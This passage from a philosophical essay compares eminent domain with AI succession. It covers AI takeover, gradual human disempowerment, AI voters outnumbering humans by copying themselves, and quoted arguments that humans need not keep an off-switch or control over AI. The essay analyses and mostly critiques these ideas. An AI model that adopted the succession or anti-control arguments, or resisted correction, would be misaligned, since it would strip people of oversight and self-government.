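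According to the article, members of a community have reciprocal duties. An owner must give way when a public project really needs her land, and the others must not make her lose more than the project requires. Since they can build the road and still pay for the land, refusing to pay breaks the arrangement that allowed them to take it. By this reasoning, an outsider can't join the arrangement by paying. The widow has no duty to give up her house to a company that has no such duties to her, and full payment from it would answer only the complaint about money.

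This goes too far if it means that people never have to give way to outsiders. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the vessel damaged the dock. Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The crew's right to stay did not depend on whether they were from Minnesota, and the dock owner had no vote on the ship's management. Payment and a serious need together seem to have been enough, though a court decided whether the need was serious and how much was owed. If the shipowner had merely expected to make more profitable use of the dock, nobody would have thought that he could seize it and pay compensation.

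### Living at someone else's mercy

Philip Pettit gives the strongest reason to object to the company even when the valuer is perfect. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when somebody can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person does. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an unwelcome order, but only because the master remains kind. Pettit calls this domination.

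Pettit doesn't object to all interference. He thinks laws and taxes don't dominate people who have enough control over the government that imposes them, through elections and the power to contest decisions in court and elsewhere. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he suggests that people in a well-run state should be able to see an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will controlling them. A widow who loses her house after a fair hearing might see it this way, though she may still be furious.

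The company's $320,000 doesn't change her position in this respect. If she buys another house, the company can take that one too and pay for it in full. A defender could say that the first payment was too small because it should have covered the insecurity of living like this. But if full payment has to cover every complaint by definition, the claim that full payment is enough becomes nearly trivial.

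Arneson could reply that insecurity is one more bad result. If the company were certain never to act badly, and the widow knew this, he would see no further wrong in its power over her, but Pettit still would. Examples can't easily settle this disagreement, because nobody has met such a taker, and people's reactions to imaginary ones may come from their experience of real ones. Kant would side with Pettit on the company, because he denied that one person's will could bind another at any price.

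On Pettit's account, much of the company's power over the widow would no longer be arbitrary if an independent court could overrule it, even if the company and the widow didn't vote in the same elections. Some elected governments also fail his test, since a persistent minority may have votes but little control.

### Does having to pay restrain officials?

Payment could still replace accountability in practice if it made takers behave well. Many economists believe that officials suffer from "fiscal illusion", meaning they overlook costs that don't appear in their budgets. If so, a government that can take land without paying will take too much, and a duty to pay will correct this.

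Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky tested the idea in Tel Aviv. Under the 40 per cent rule, officials can take up to 40 per cent of a parcel without paying. In June 2001 Israel's Supreme Court unexpectedly added a second incentive by ruling that a city that takes an entire parcel must pay for all of it, rather than for 60 per cent as before. After the ruling, taking 99 per cent of a parcel worth $1 million would cost $590,000, and taking the last one per cent would cost another $410,000.

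If officials cared only about their budget, one would expect them to have taken close to 40 per cent of many parcels, to get as much free land as possible, and to have avoided taking whole parcels after 2001. The researchers collected the city's published notices from 1990 to 2014 and had full data for 3,140 takings, or 97 per cent of the total.

Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky found neither pattern. Takings of 40 per cent of a parcel or less made up 43 per cent of the total, but about four-fifths of these were for a quarter of the parcel or less. Only three per cent of all takings were for between 35 and 45 per cent of a parcel. Whole-parcel takings made up 42 per cent. In the published version, they report that this share fell briefly after the ruling and then rose above its earlier level. The average share of whole-parcel takings per project was 37 per cent both before and after the ruling,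 and the number of projects a year fell only slightly, from about 19 to 17.

The ruling applied to the whole country at once, so the study has no comparison city, and nobody knows how many whole parcels Tel Aviv would have taken without it. Officials had other reasons not to leave owners with slivers of land. Courts would probably have rejected an obvious attempt to avoid payment, and in 2003 the attorney general told authorities to pay in full when only a few per cent of a parcel remained. The type of project also affects how much land a city takes, since a park usually needs a whole plot, while widening a road may need only the edge of one.

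The evidence at the 40 per cent mark is harder to explain away. Officials could have taken more land without paying, but mostly didn't. This may be partly because unneeded land costs money to maintain and brings in no property tax. The researchers cautiously conclude that planning needs and fairness shaped these decisions more than the duty to pay did.

The study gives little support to the hope that compensation alone could restrain takers, at least officials who spend public money. It also doesn't show what an unaccountable taker would do. Tel Aviv's planning commission was the elected city council, Israeli courts could review its decisions, and it had to announce its takings publicly. Any of these might explain why officials didn't take land they could have taken without paying.

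A company that spends its own money would probably respond more to the price, as Bell expects. But it would also gain more from a low valuation, as pipeline companies already do, and so have a reason to use any influence it had over the valuer. The owner therefore needs an independent valuer more when payment restrains the taker more effectively.

### Necessary, or the usual safeguard?

Not every forced transfer strictly requires the taker itself to be accountable. The shipowner in Duluth answered to the dock owner only through a court, and Bell's private takers would be in much the same position. In both cases, though, an accountable institution decides when someone may take property and what they must pay.

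Whether that institution is necessary in principle depends on whether Arneson or Pettit is right. For Arneson, accountability is the usual way to ensure other things, mainly a fair price, a real need and an honest decision, so a perfectly reliable substitute would do just as well. Pettit thinks no substitute would be enough, because the wrong lies in the taker's uncontrolled power over the owner. Kant reaches the same conclusion on different grounds.

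In practice the two views are closer than they seem. Arneson's substitute for accountability has to be reliable, and the widow has no reason to take the company's word that it is. To prove it, the company would have to submit its valuations and forecasts to people who could reject them, and it would then be accountable at least for those.

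## Does the argument show that AI successors could never take what humans hold?

People who hope that AI will take over from humanity argue, much like the company that wants the widow's house, that someone else could do more with what the present owners have. Writing on AI succession from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to make this comparison. Most of it is about whether humans should give up control at all, and only a little is about what could give an AI system a right to take it.

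The journalist Sigal Samuel calls these people AI successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She defines them as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir", think it wrong to restrain the machines, and would hand over the world even if humans then died out. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes this definition and objects that the label hides a larger group, who want posthumans to replace our species and expect to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Nobody takes anything from people who join willingly, but those who decline would be in the position of the owners who refused to sell.

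### The case for succession

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. People may soon be able to design artificial creatures with whatever minds and bodies they choose. Shiller concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives.

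Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wrote in *A Worthy Successor* (2023) that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it govern in humanity's place. He doesn't think power alone would qualify a machine, and he has argued against a reckless race to build one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that he opposes tormenting or destroying people but is open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

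Both arguments rely on the claim that the new holder would make better use of the resources. Suppose the earth's resources support lives worth 10 in total if humans hold them and 100 if Shiller's creatures do, and that the change itself loses 5. Replacing humans then yields a net gain of 85. But somebody may later design other creatures who could get 1,000 out of the same resources, and by the same reasoning Shiller's creatures would have to be replaced too. This is Justice O'Connor's worry about the Motel 6 and the Ritz-Carlton on a larger scale. Faggella might not mind, since he compares humanity to a torch and cares more about the flame it passes on, but anyone who thinks that holders have some claim of their own will object strongly.

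Shiller's conclusion is also about what humans ought to do, and a duty to give something up doesn't create a right for others to seize it. A rich man may have a strong moral reason to leave half his money to a hospital, but the hospital's trustees may not take it without his consent. Even if Shiller is right, it would take a further argument to show that AI systems may take anything from people who refuse.

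Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, compares AIs to children. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that humans must always control AI. It gives less support to AI succession, because grown children can't take the family house by forcing their parents out, and a court will stop them if they try.

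In public debate, the better use people cite is often survival. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found six chains in which superintelligent AI saves humanity from threats such as engineered pathogens, and four in which AI carries life from Earth into space. An AI could protect people without replacing them, so only the argument about space gives much support to succession.

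Some leaders of AI companies reject the idea of AI taking over from humans. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, opposed a "handover" of society to AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He added that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". His view is close to step 1 of the accountability argument, that a forced transfer needs some ground beyond the better use itself.

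### What humans would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of power. Power to act is the ability to do many different things, and above all to build a good life. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. This second kind need not be bad. A basketball coach has a lot of power over the players, but they agreed to it and it serves their interests.

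Bales then describes three losses that an AI takeover could bring. People might lose their power to get food and shelter, make friends and lead meaningful lives (incapacitation). AI systems might hold illegitimate power over them (domination). Humanity might lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate but, following Pettit, suggests that it matters whether the holder could ignore people's interests.

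Humans could suffer some of these losses without the others. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a vision common in San Francisco, in which people live comfortably in a civilisation that AI directs. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they intended. With better health and more free time, people in such a world might have more power to act than anyone has now, but no say in where their society was going.

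Eminent domain normally takes property without taking away the owner's vote. Susette Kelo lost her house, which reduced her power to act, but she could still vote, and the city's power over her stayed within limits that a legislature could tighten. Money can make up for at least part of a loss like hers, but it can't make up for disenfranchisement in the same way, because someone with a large income and no influence depends on whoever provides the income.

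Bales is cautious about how likely any of this is. He asks what would follow if AI systems gained substantial power, and concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong AI, which he regards as speculative.

### Would AI successors have to be unaccountable?

The "never" in step 5 of the accountability argument holds only if AI successors *couldn't* be accountable. Predicting that they won't be accountable doesn't show that they couldn't be. Similarly, Washington cleared slums under officials its residents could not vote out, but that doesn't make every taking by the city's later elected governments illegitimate.

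The owners in New London needed reasons and somebody who could reverse the decision, not someone to blame. Judges can make a city return a house even though a city has no conscience. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) reports general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents, so people can't hold them morally accountable for what they do. But an AI system seems to meet the same standard as a city if it can explain a decision and humans can undo it, whether or not it can feel guilty.

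Power is a more serious problem. Bales points out that very capable AI systems could avoid any pressure to take account of human interests. If humans could overrule such a system only while it let them, they would be like Pettit's slave with a kind master. The system might obey every judgment for a century without being accountable.

One reply is that human governments also obey courts partly by choice. Judges have no army, and a president who obeys an unwelcome ruling does so partly because officials, soldiers and voters might refuse to support him if he didn't. Those people are numerous and disagree with one another, and a population of AI systems might be like that too. Bales allows that AI systems could build institutions that limit their members' power over humans or make it legitimate. But if the systems were all copies of one model, they might all decide to ignore a ruling at once.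 Whether AI successors can be accountable therefore depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how many independent systems there will be and whether some of them would enforce a judgment against the others.

The argument can be made to show "never" by defining a successor as a system whose decisions humans can no longer reverse. No successor would then be accountable, because a system that humans could still remove would not count as one. This makes the argument valid but much narrower. It would not apply to an AI system that owned half the land in Connecticut and obeyed the state's courts, though most people would want to know whether such a system had a right to the land.

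Humans might authorise a transfer by vote, use AI systems as agents of their own government, or let AI systems take property under review by human courts. If any of these arrangements worked, it would be too strong to say that AI successors could never take what humans hold.

### Handing over by vote

A vote in favour looks unlikely at present. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) cites a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* adds that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all, and that no one has voted on this. But opinions change, and people might vote for a machine that had cured several cancers.

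Suppose 80 per cent vote to hand over control to AI successors. People who lose a vote are normally bound by the result, even if they lose their homes. Christiano, who gives one of the best accounts of why, appeals to the equal say that voting gives everyone. But he thinks a majority loses its authority when it takes away a minority's political rights. A handover would take away everyone's political rights, which is more even-handed but no better for the 20 per cent who voted against it.

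Newfoundland has come closer than most places to handing over power by vote. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire and nearly bankrupt, and its elected legislature voted to suspend self-government. From 1934 a commission appointed by London ran the country, with no elected assembly. In 1949 Newfoundland joined Canada, after 52 per cent of voters chose to in a referendum. The minority lost their chance of an independent country, but they gained votes in Canadian elections. The earlier surrender was reversible only because Britain, whose government answered to British voters, chose to offer Newfoundlanders a way out. If they had surrendered to a taker that nobody could remove, they would have had to hope that it made a similar offer.

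Locke was willing to count a majority's consent as everyone's, but he limited what people could give away on others' behalf. In the *Second Treatise* he says that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws, because the people only delegated that power to it. That would rule out what Newfoundland's legislature did, though perhaps not a referendum. He also says that a father can't give away his son's liberty, so the son, once grown, is as free as his father was. On this view, today's voters could at most hand over what is theirs.

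In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson tried to calculate how long one generation's decisions may last. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it but not exhaust it. From French mortality tables he worked out that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 18 years and 8 months, and he concluded that a constitution or law should expire after 19 years unless a new majority adopted it again. The figure would be higher now because people live longer. A handover would pass his test if later voters could end it. If they couldn't, it would be the most extreme case of the entrenchment that worried Serkin, and eminent domain could not remedy it, because those voters would no longer control that power.

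Shiller's version partly escapes this objection, because if humans die out, no later generations can complain that their ancestors gave away what was theirs. Extinction would then wrong fewer people than a comfortable handover that millions were born into. I think this strange result shows that the claims of the unborn can't be the whole objection to replacement. Living people have claims too, and many of them want children. Unless they all agreed to have none, someone would have to stop them, which would be a far worse taking than New London's.

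### AI systems working for a human government

AI systems could also help a human-elected government take property. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, Luukas Ilves, the Estonian government's former chief information officer, discusses how AI agents could speed up public services, for example by issuing a building permit in minutes. An agent could presumably also draw up a road scheme, value the houses on the route and write to the owners. If the council then votes on the scheme, the council is the taker, and the agent has the role that the consultants had in New London.

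The vote has to be a real decision, however. A council that meets twice a month and spends four hours each time on takings, at ten minutes each, can consider 48 a month. If its AI system proposes 1,000 a month and the council approves them all, more than 95 per cent of the owners will lose their property without any elected person having thought about them. In *AI #191*, Zvi says that a jury's job is to check the legal system, which a more accurate machine wouldn't do. He thinks people probably want human jurors who can question an AI and can overrule it only deliberately. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that powerful people may press the firms that make AIs to slant them. An owner might therefore need a way to hold the firm accountable as well as the council.

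AI agents could take land legitimately where humans really make the decisions. But those agents aren't successors, because humans still have control. This arrangement therefore doesn't show that AI successors could ever take land legitimately.

Control may also pass to AI without any forced transfer. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. Its owners have good commercial reasons to stop interfering, and if this happens across the economy, humans gradually lose their primacy, though no property is condemned and every sale could be voluntary. The accountability argument concerns forced transfers, so it would not cover this route to succession, which may be likelier than seizure.

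### Human courts over AI takers

Suppose instead that an AI system runs a pipeline company, takes land under a licence from Congress, and obeys human judges. If a court orders it to give back a field, it does, as Johnston had to. Its takings would be about as legitimate as those of a company with human managers, so someone who accepts the Natural Gas Act can't consistently say that AI systems could *never* take what humans hold.

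Review as lax as New York's would offer little protection, though, because a capable AI system could quickly conceive of a public purpose for taking any plot in the state. Judges have been able to defer to takers partly because taking land is slow, expensive and embarrassing for the humans who do it. They would have to review takings much more strictly if the taker faced none of these constraints.

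A ruling also needs somebody to enforce it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, and Georgia ignored the ruling. Three years later the federal government signed a treaty with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their own government. The treaty promised $5 million and land further west. In 1838 soldiers drove out most of the people who had stayed, and thousands died. A favourable judgment, a promised payment and a treaty made in their name did not protect the Cherokee from a stronger power determined to remove them.

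### What a replaced community would keep

Eminent domain moves an owner out of one place, but she remains a member of the community that moved her. Replacement would remove the community as well. A peaceful handover is somewhere between the two, and the table sets out the differences.

| | Owner whose house a city takes | People after a peaceful handover | People whom AI successors replace |
|---|---|---|---|
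| Payment | Market price | Perhaps a generous income | No one left to spend it |
| Power to build a good life | Mostly kept | Kept, perhaps increased | Lost |
| Vote on who governs | Kept | Lost, or only advisory | Lost |
| Courts that can overrule the taker | Kept | Only if the AI systems obey | Lost |

Each defence of eminent domain relies on something in the first column. Market-value compensation assumes that the owner can use the money to buy another house nearby. Michelman's reciprocity assumes that people who lose from one project can gain from later ones, but after replacement there would be no later projects for humans. Elections can discipline a taker only if the people who object are still there to vote.

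So an accountable taker would have no precedent either. If an elected human government held hearings, paid for the objectors' lawyers, won a referendum and then replaced its population with Shiller's creatures, it would have done everything that step 2 requires, but nothing in takings law comes near to authorising the replacement. American law is much stricter about membership than about land. Beys Afroyim, a naturalised American, voted in an Israeli election in 1951, and the government treated him as having lost his citizenship. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Congress can't take away a person's citizenship without his consent. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, only a liability rule protects an American's house against the government, which can take the house if it pays compensation but can't take his citizenship at any price.

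Because replacement has no precedent, a successionist can't justify it by analogy with eminent domain. Even if accountable governments may take houses, it doesn't follow that they may take everything, including the community to which they were accountable. The lack of a precedent doesn't prove that replacement would be wrong, though, since no court has ever had to consider it.

### What about animals?

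Humans take land from animals all the time, and animals can't vote, sue or attend a hearing. Farms alone cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. If accountability is necessary for a legitimate better-use transfer, these takings look illegitimate. If they are legitimate anyway, an AI successor could make the same argument for taking from us. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who doesn't expect AI to doom humanity, compares how a superintelligence might regard humans to how we regard a hornet nest in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*.

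One answer is to accept that humans have been doing wrong. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that different animals have different political claims on us. Domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, with humans to interpret and represent their interests. Untamed animals that live among us, such as pigeons, should have a secure right to stay. Wild animals should count as sovereign communities on their own territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't ask people to abandon existing cities, but they would stop humans from settling or exploiting new wild land as though nobody lived there.

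*Zoopolis* argues that we should mostly leave wild animals' land alone because animals such as wolves aren't part of our political community. If the same holds between AI successors and humans, humans get more protection than the accountability argument gives them, since a powerful outsider would have to stay out rather than hold a fair hearing before taking their land. But people who want to use *Zoopolis* against AI successors would also have to apply it to their own farms and suburbs, and few are ready to do so.

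Others will say that accountability is owed only to beings who can ask for reasons and judge the answers. Humans can do this and hornets can't, however much cleverer than us the taker is. *Artificial Persons* (2026) similarly grounds human dignity in our higher cognitive faculties rather than "the qualities we share with shrimp". This answers the charge of inconsistency, but babies can't ask for reasons either, and few people think that a city may take a baby's inherited house without answering to a guardian. If guardians can stand in for babies, it's hard to see why they couldn't stand in for wolves.

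American law already does a little of this. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, used eminent domain to take farms for the Tellico Dam, including land beside the planned lake that it wanted for development. The farmers could not stop the dam, but a lawsuit to protect a small fish called the snail darter delayed it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that finishing the dam would break the Endangered Species Act, which lets any citizen go to court on a protected species' behalf. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and the agency closed the dam's gates. The fish had good lawyers and a strong statute, but it had no way to object when Congress made the exemption.

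## Would a political community shared by humans and AIs be enough?

Humans and AI systems might one day belong to a single political community, in which AIs vote, sue and hold office as people do. An owner whose land an AI wanted would then be better off than the snail darter, because she could vote for the body that decides. Step 3 of the accountability argument would no longer be an obstacle. But under that step, a shared community is necessary for accountability and may not be sufficient. The 20 households in the town example share a community with the people who outvote them, and they still lose every vote.

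### Barnett's peaceful transition

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, has argued that people should be willing to share power with AIs in this way. He thinks humans could lose their dominance peacefully. Their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making would shrink, perhaps to very little, but they would keep their rights and property. Unlike the successionists, he doesn't want AIs to replace humanity.

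His model is the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance, but many stayed rich because most of the new wealth came from growth and was not taken from their estates. If humans own all 100 units of wealth today and 500 of 10,000 units later, their share falls to a twentieth, but they become five times richer.

This comparison looks better in Britain's case than in other countries'. French revolutionaries confiscated the estates of nobles who fled, and Russia's new government abolished private ownership of land in 1917 without compensation. Aristocrats who lost their estates became poorer in absolute terms, not just relative to others.

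Barnett also makes a moral argument. People let human children grow up, gain adult legal freedoms and use them to become powerful, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same freedoms to an AI with a similar kind of mind merely because it is made of different material. He thinks many plans for controlling AI resemble parents engineering a child's genes so that the child exists only to serve them, and rewriting the child's wishes whenever they conflict with the parents' own, which would horrify most people. He accepts that people know much less about AIs than about children, and so should extend freedoms gradually. He adds a practical reason to extend them, which is that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less to gain from violence.

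A mass taking would count as a failure of Barnett's scenario, because he would not call the transition peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth and left people poor, or subverted politics until humans had no rights. He therefore agrees with the accountability argument about which outcome to avoid. But ruling that outcome out by definition doesn't make it unlikely, and owners can lose a great deal without any theft. A parliament with an AI majority could condemn Mrs Dery's street for a data centre, pay the market price and follow every rule.

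Barnett relies on law to protect humans. He points out that any one person is already far weaker than everybody else combined, but most people don't live in fear of the rest because legal institutions protect them. Critics reply that chimpanzees could not have designed a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. Neither comparison is very close. Unlike chimpanzees, people would have the chance to write the first laws that the more powerful newcomers would live under. But the laws that protect a weak person today also protect her stronger neighbours from one another, which gives those neighbours a reason to defend them. AIs would have a similar reason if they owned land under the same rules as humans. If they held their wealth in some other form, such as computer chips, they could change the law on houses without losing anything themselves.

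### Voters who can be copied

Giving each adult human and each sufficiently capable AI one vote is the obvious way to share power, but it could let AIs multiply their votes by copying themselves, which can take minutes if the hardware is available. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen among digital minds within a fraction of a human lifetime.

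Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one million AI voters, and the number of AIs doubles every month. After *n* months there are 2ⁿ million AIs, so there are 64 million after six months and 128 million, a majority of voters, after seven. The last column of the table shows what happens if the country also divides a fixed budget of $2 trillion a year equally among all its voters.

| Months | AI voters | AI share of the vote | Yearly payment per voter |
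|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1% | $19,802 |
| 6 | 64 million | 39% | $12,195 |
| 7 | 128 million | 56% | $8,772 |
| 10 | 1,024 million | 91% | $1,779 |

Starting with fewer AIs doesn't help much, since even 1,000 would outnumber the humans after 17 doublings. The doubling time matters more. With one doubling a year, the humans would keep their majority for over six years even from the larger starting number. A real AI population would eventually run short of chips and electricity, though not necessarily before it passed 100 million.

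Equal treatment is enough to shrink the payments, even if nobody is hostile to humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect an AI supermajority to control both such payments and the system of property rights, so every protection that ordinary law gives owners would depend on that supermajority. This is more worrying because, as Barnett's critics have argued, humans start out with all the wealth, and AIs that can be copied cheaply might earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware. Most voters could then be poor AIs, while a small, rich minority of humans held the property.

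Copies of one program are likely to agree with one another far more often than people do, and whoever pays for the copies can choose which program to copy. Humans could then become a persistent minority within months. The AIs might not vote as a bloc, though, and if 128 million of them divided evenly between two parties, 100 million humans would decide the election.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss several remedies. They argue that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, no country would let the person who could afford the most duplicates win elections. A country might require someone who makes copies to share her vote with them. In the example, each of the original million AIs has become 128 AIs after seven months, so each of those would have 1/128 of a vote, and the AIs would still have only a million votes between them. A country could also limit reproduction by quota, or make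 anyone who creates a new mind post a bond large enough to meet its needs.

These rules need not be unfair to AIs, because Shulman and Bostrom test them by asking whether people would accept them for humans in the same position. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Countries would certainly regulate it, whatever they now think about the freedom to have children.

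Enforcing the rules is harder. A company could avoid sharing votes by training a slightly different program and calling it a new person. One suggestion from online discussions is to give less weight to voters who closely resemble other voters. But another participant pointed out that someone could get round this by randomly changing traits that don't matter, such as a favourite colour, while keeping the political ones. The critical essay *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues more broadly that this kind of proposal adapts ideas about human rights to a world they may not fit. If a mind can split into a thousand and merge again within hours, it's unclear how many voters it is.

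A bond would slow down poor creators but not rich ones. A quota would work better, but whoever has the majority can change it. Before the seventh doubling, humans would have to put the quota in a form that later majorities can't easily alter.

### Elections that go on without mattering

Even if the rules on copying AIs work and humans keep most of the votes, those votes may lose much of their force if the government no longer needs the voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people influence governments partly by voting and protesting, but also because governments need them to earn taxable income, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

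AI could remove this dependence one function at a time. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would get most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. It could use machines that obey every order in place of police officers who might refuse one. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Elections would continue, but the government could ignore the results with less risk each year. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Companies and ministries would keep choosing the cheaper or faster option, because those that didn't would fall behind.

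Suppose 30 houses bring a city $150,000 a year in property tax, and a data centre on the same land would bring $6 million. Under *Kelo*, the extra tax can count as a public purpose. At present the council also has to consider that the residents teach in the city's schools, run its shops and pay other taxes, and that people like them leave an unhappy city. If the city needed none of this from them, their votes would be their only influence over the council. They would have the same hearing, compensation and elections as the owners in New London, but the city would lose almost nothing if they left.

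Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with historical evidence but do not test it. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers from their people, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed how far tax collection relies on voluntary compliance. They also cite rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

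Oil states vary more than this suggests. Norway found oil under the North Sea in 1969 and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong and the state still needed its workers' taxes. Today's democracies would also enter an AI economy with working institutions, but they might lose their workers' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens. The Gulf states are a better warning of a future in which people live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

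Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Governments don't need their labour, yet old people are among the groups that politicians are most careful not to offend. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them. But workers have their own reasons to vote for pensions, because they expect to grow old and have parents to support, whereas no AI expects to become a human.

Paying everyone an income from the profits of AI would not solve the problem either, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People who once financed the state would depend on it for their living, which would shift power from them to the state. An owner who objected to a taking would be opposing the state she relied on for her income.

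### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, is not persuaded by the economic part. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that some humans would still own capital, and he guesses that this kind of decline is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI systems could be very good if they share human goals, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

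Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker whose savings are stolen still has her wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left. If the defenders are right, forced transfers would become far more serious in an economy where people can't earn a living, because they could not make up for an underpaid taking with later income. Davidson's alternative would also do little to protect ordinary owners, because if a few people owned nearly all the AI systems, a government could just as easily stop needing everyone else.

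The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) when humans were ever in control. Another critic observes that even a large majority of citizens can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* similarly objects that the argument rests on the assumption that existing institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves, and that nobody has accurately measured whether they do.

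The history of urban renewal supports these critics up to a point, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are fairly responsive to people now. Losing even weak control could be serious, especially if people can't get it back. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo on how this might happen. Humans are slow, so organisations delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use, and resisting becomes harder.

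A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would solve gradual disempowerment. Defenders of the argument ask whose correction it would accept. A city's AI system would presumably answer to the city, as its planning department does, so it could obey perfectly and still be no more accountable than the department to someone whose house is on the route of a new road.

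They also point to the British monarchy, since officials still collect taxes in the King's name although he has almost no say over them. A critic replied that English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. The comparison may therefore show that people notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it, which would be some reason to doubt that humans would lose theirs without resisting.

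In his essay on the paper, Zvi accepts the argument but writes that "all known options seem horrible". Kulveit and colleagues list several options, including limits on the assets AI systems may own, but call such limits stopgaps. A country that adopted them on its own might fall behind countries that didn't.

### What might protect human owners

Zimbabwe's independence constitution, negotiated in London in 1979, gave the white minority several of the usual protections for an outnumbered group. White people were about three per cent of the population, and a few thousand white farmers held around 40 per cent of the land, much of which colonial governments had taken from Africans. The constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters and required the government to pay owners properly for any land it took. For several years, only a unanimous vote of that house could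 weaken these guarantees.

Reserved seats provide some accountability, because their holders can question ministers and will lose their seats if they neglect their voters. Their influence depends on how the other members vote. If humans had ten seats in a parliament of 100 and two AI parties had 45 apiece, each would need human support to outvote the other. If one AI party had 60, it could ignore the human members. In Zimbabwe, the white members could be outvoted on any ordinary bill, and parliament abolished their seats in 1987, as soon as the constitution allowed this without unanimity. A guarantee of half the seats would be much stronger, amounting to a veto, since no bill could pass without some human votes.

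A human veto over takings from humans could work in two ways, with different results for the accountability argument. If each owner could refuse, the veto would be a fixed limit, and eminent domain would no longer apply to humans. Nobody would have to give an owner reasons, since she could just say no. If an elected human chamber had the veto, an AI government would have to persuade it that each taking was worthwhile, which would make the government accountable to humans as a group. That would not protect every owner, because the other humans might agree to sacrifice her street in return for something they wanted, as New London's all-human council did.

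A collective veto would also bring back the holdout problem on a larger scale, with the whole human chamber acting like the last owner to sell. Cyprus's 1960 constitution let the minority Turkish Cypriot members block some laws, including tax laws. They blocked tax laws during a dispute over a different issue, the government had trouble collecting taxes, and by the end of 1963 the arrangement had collapsed in violence.

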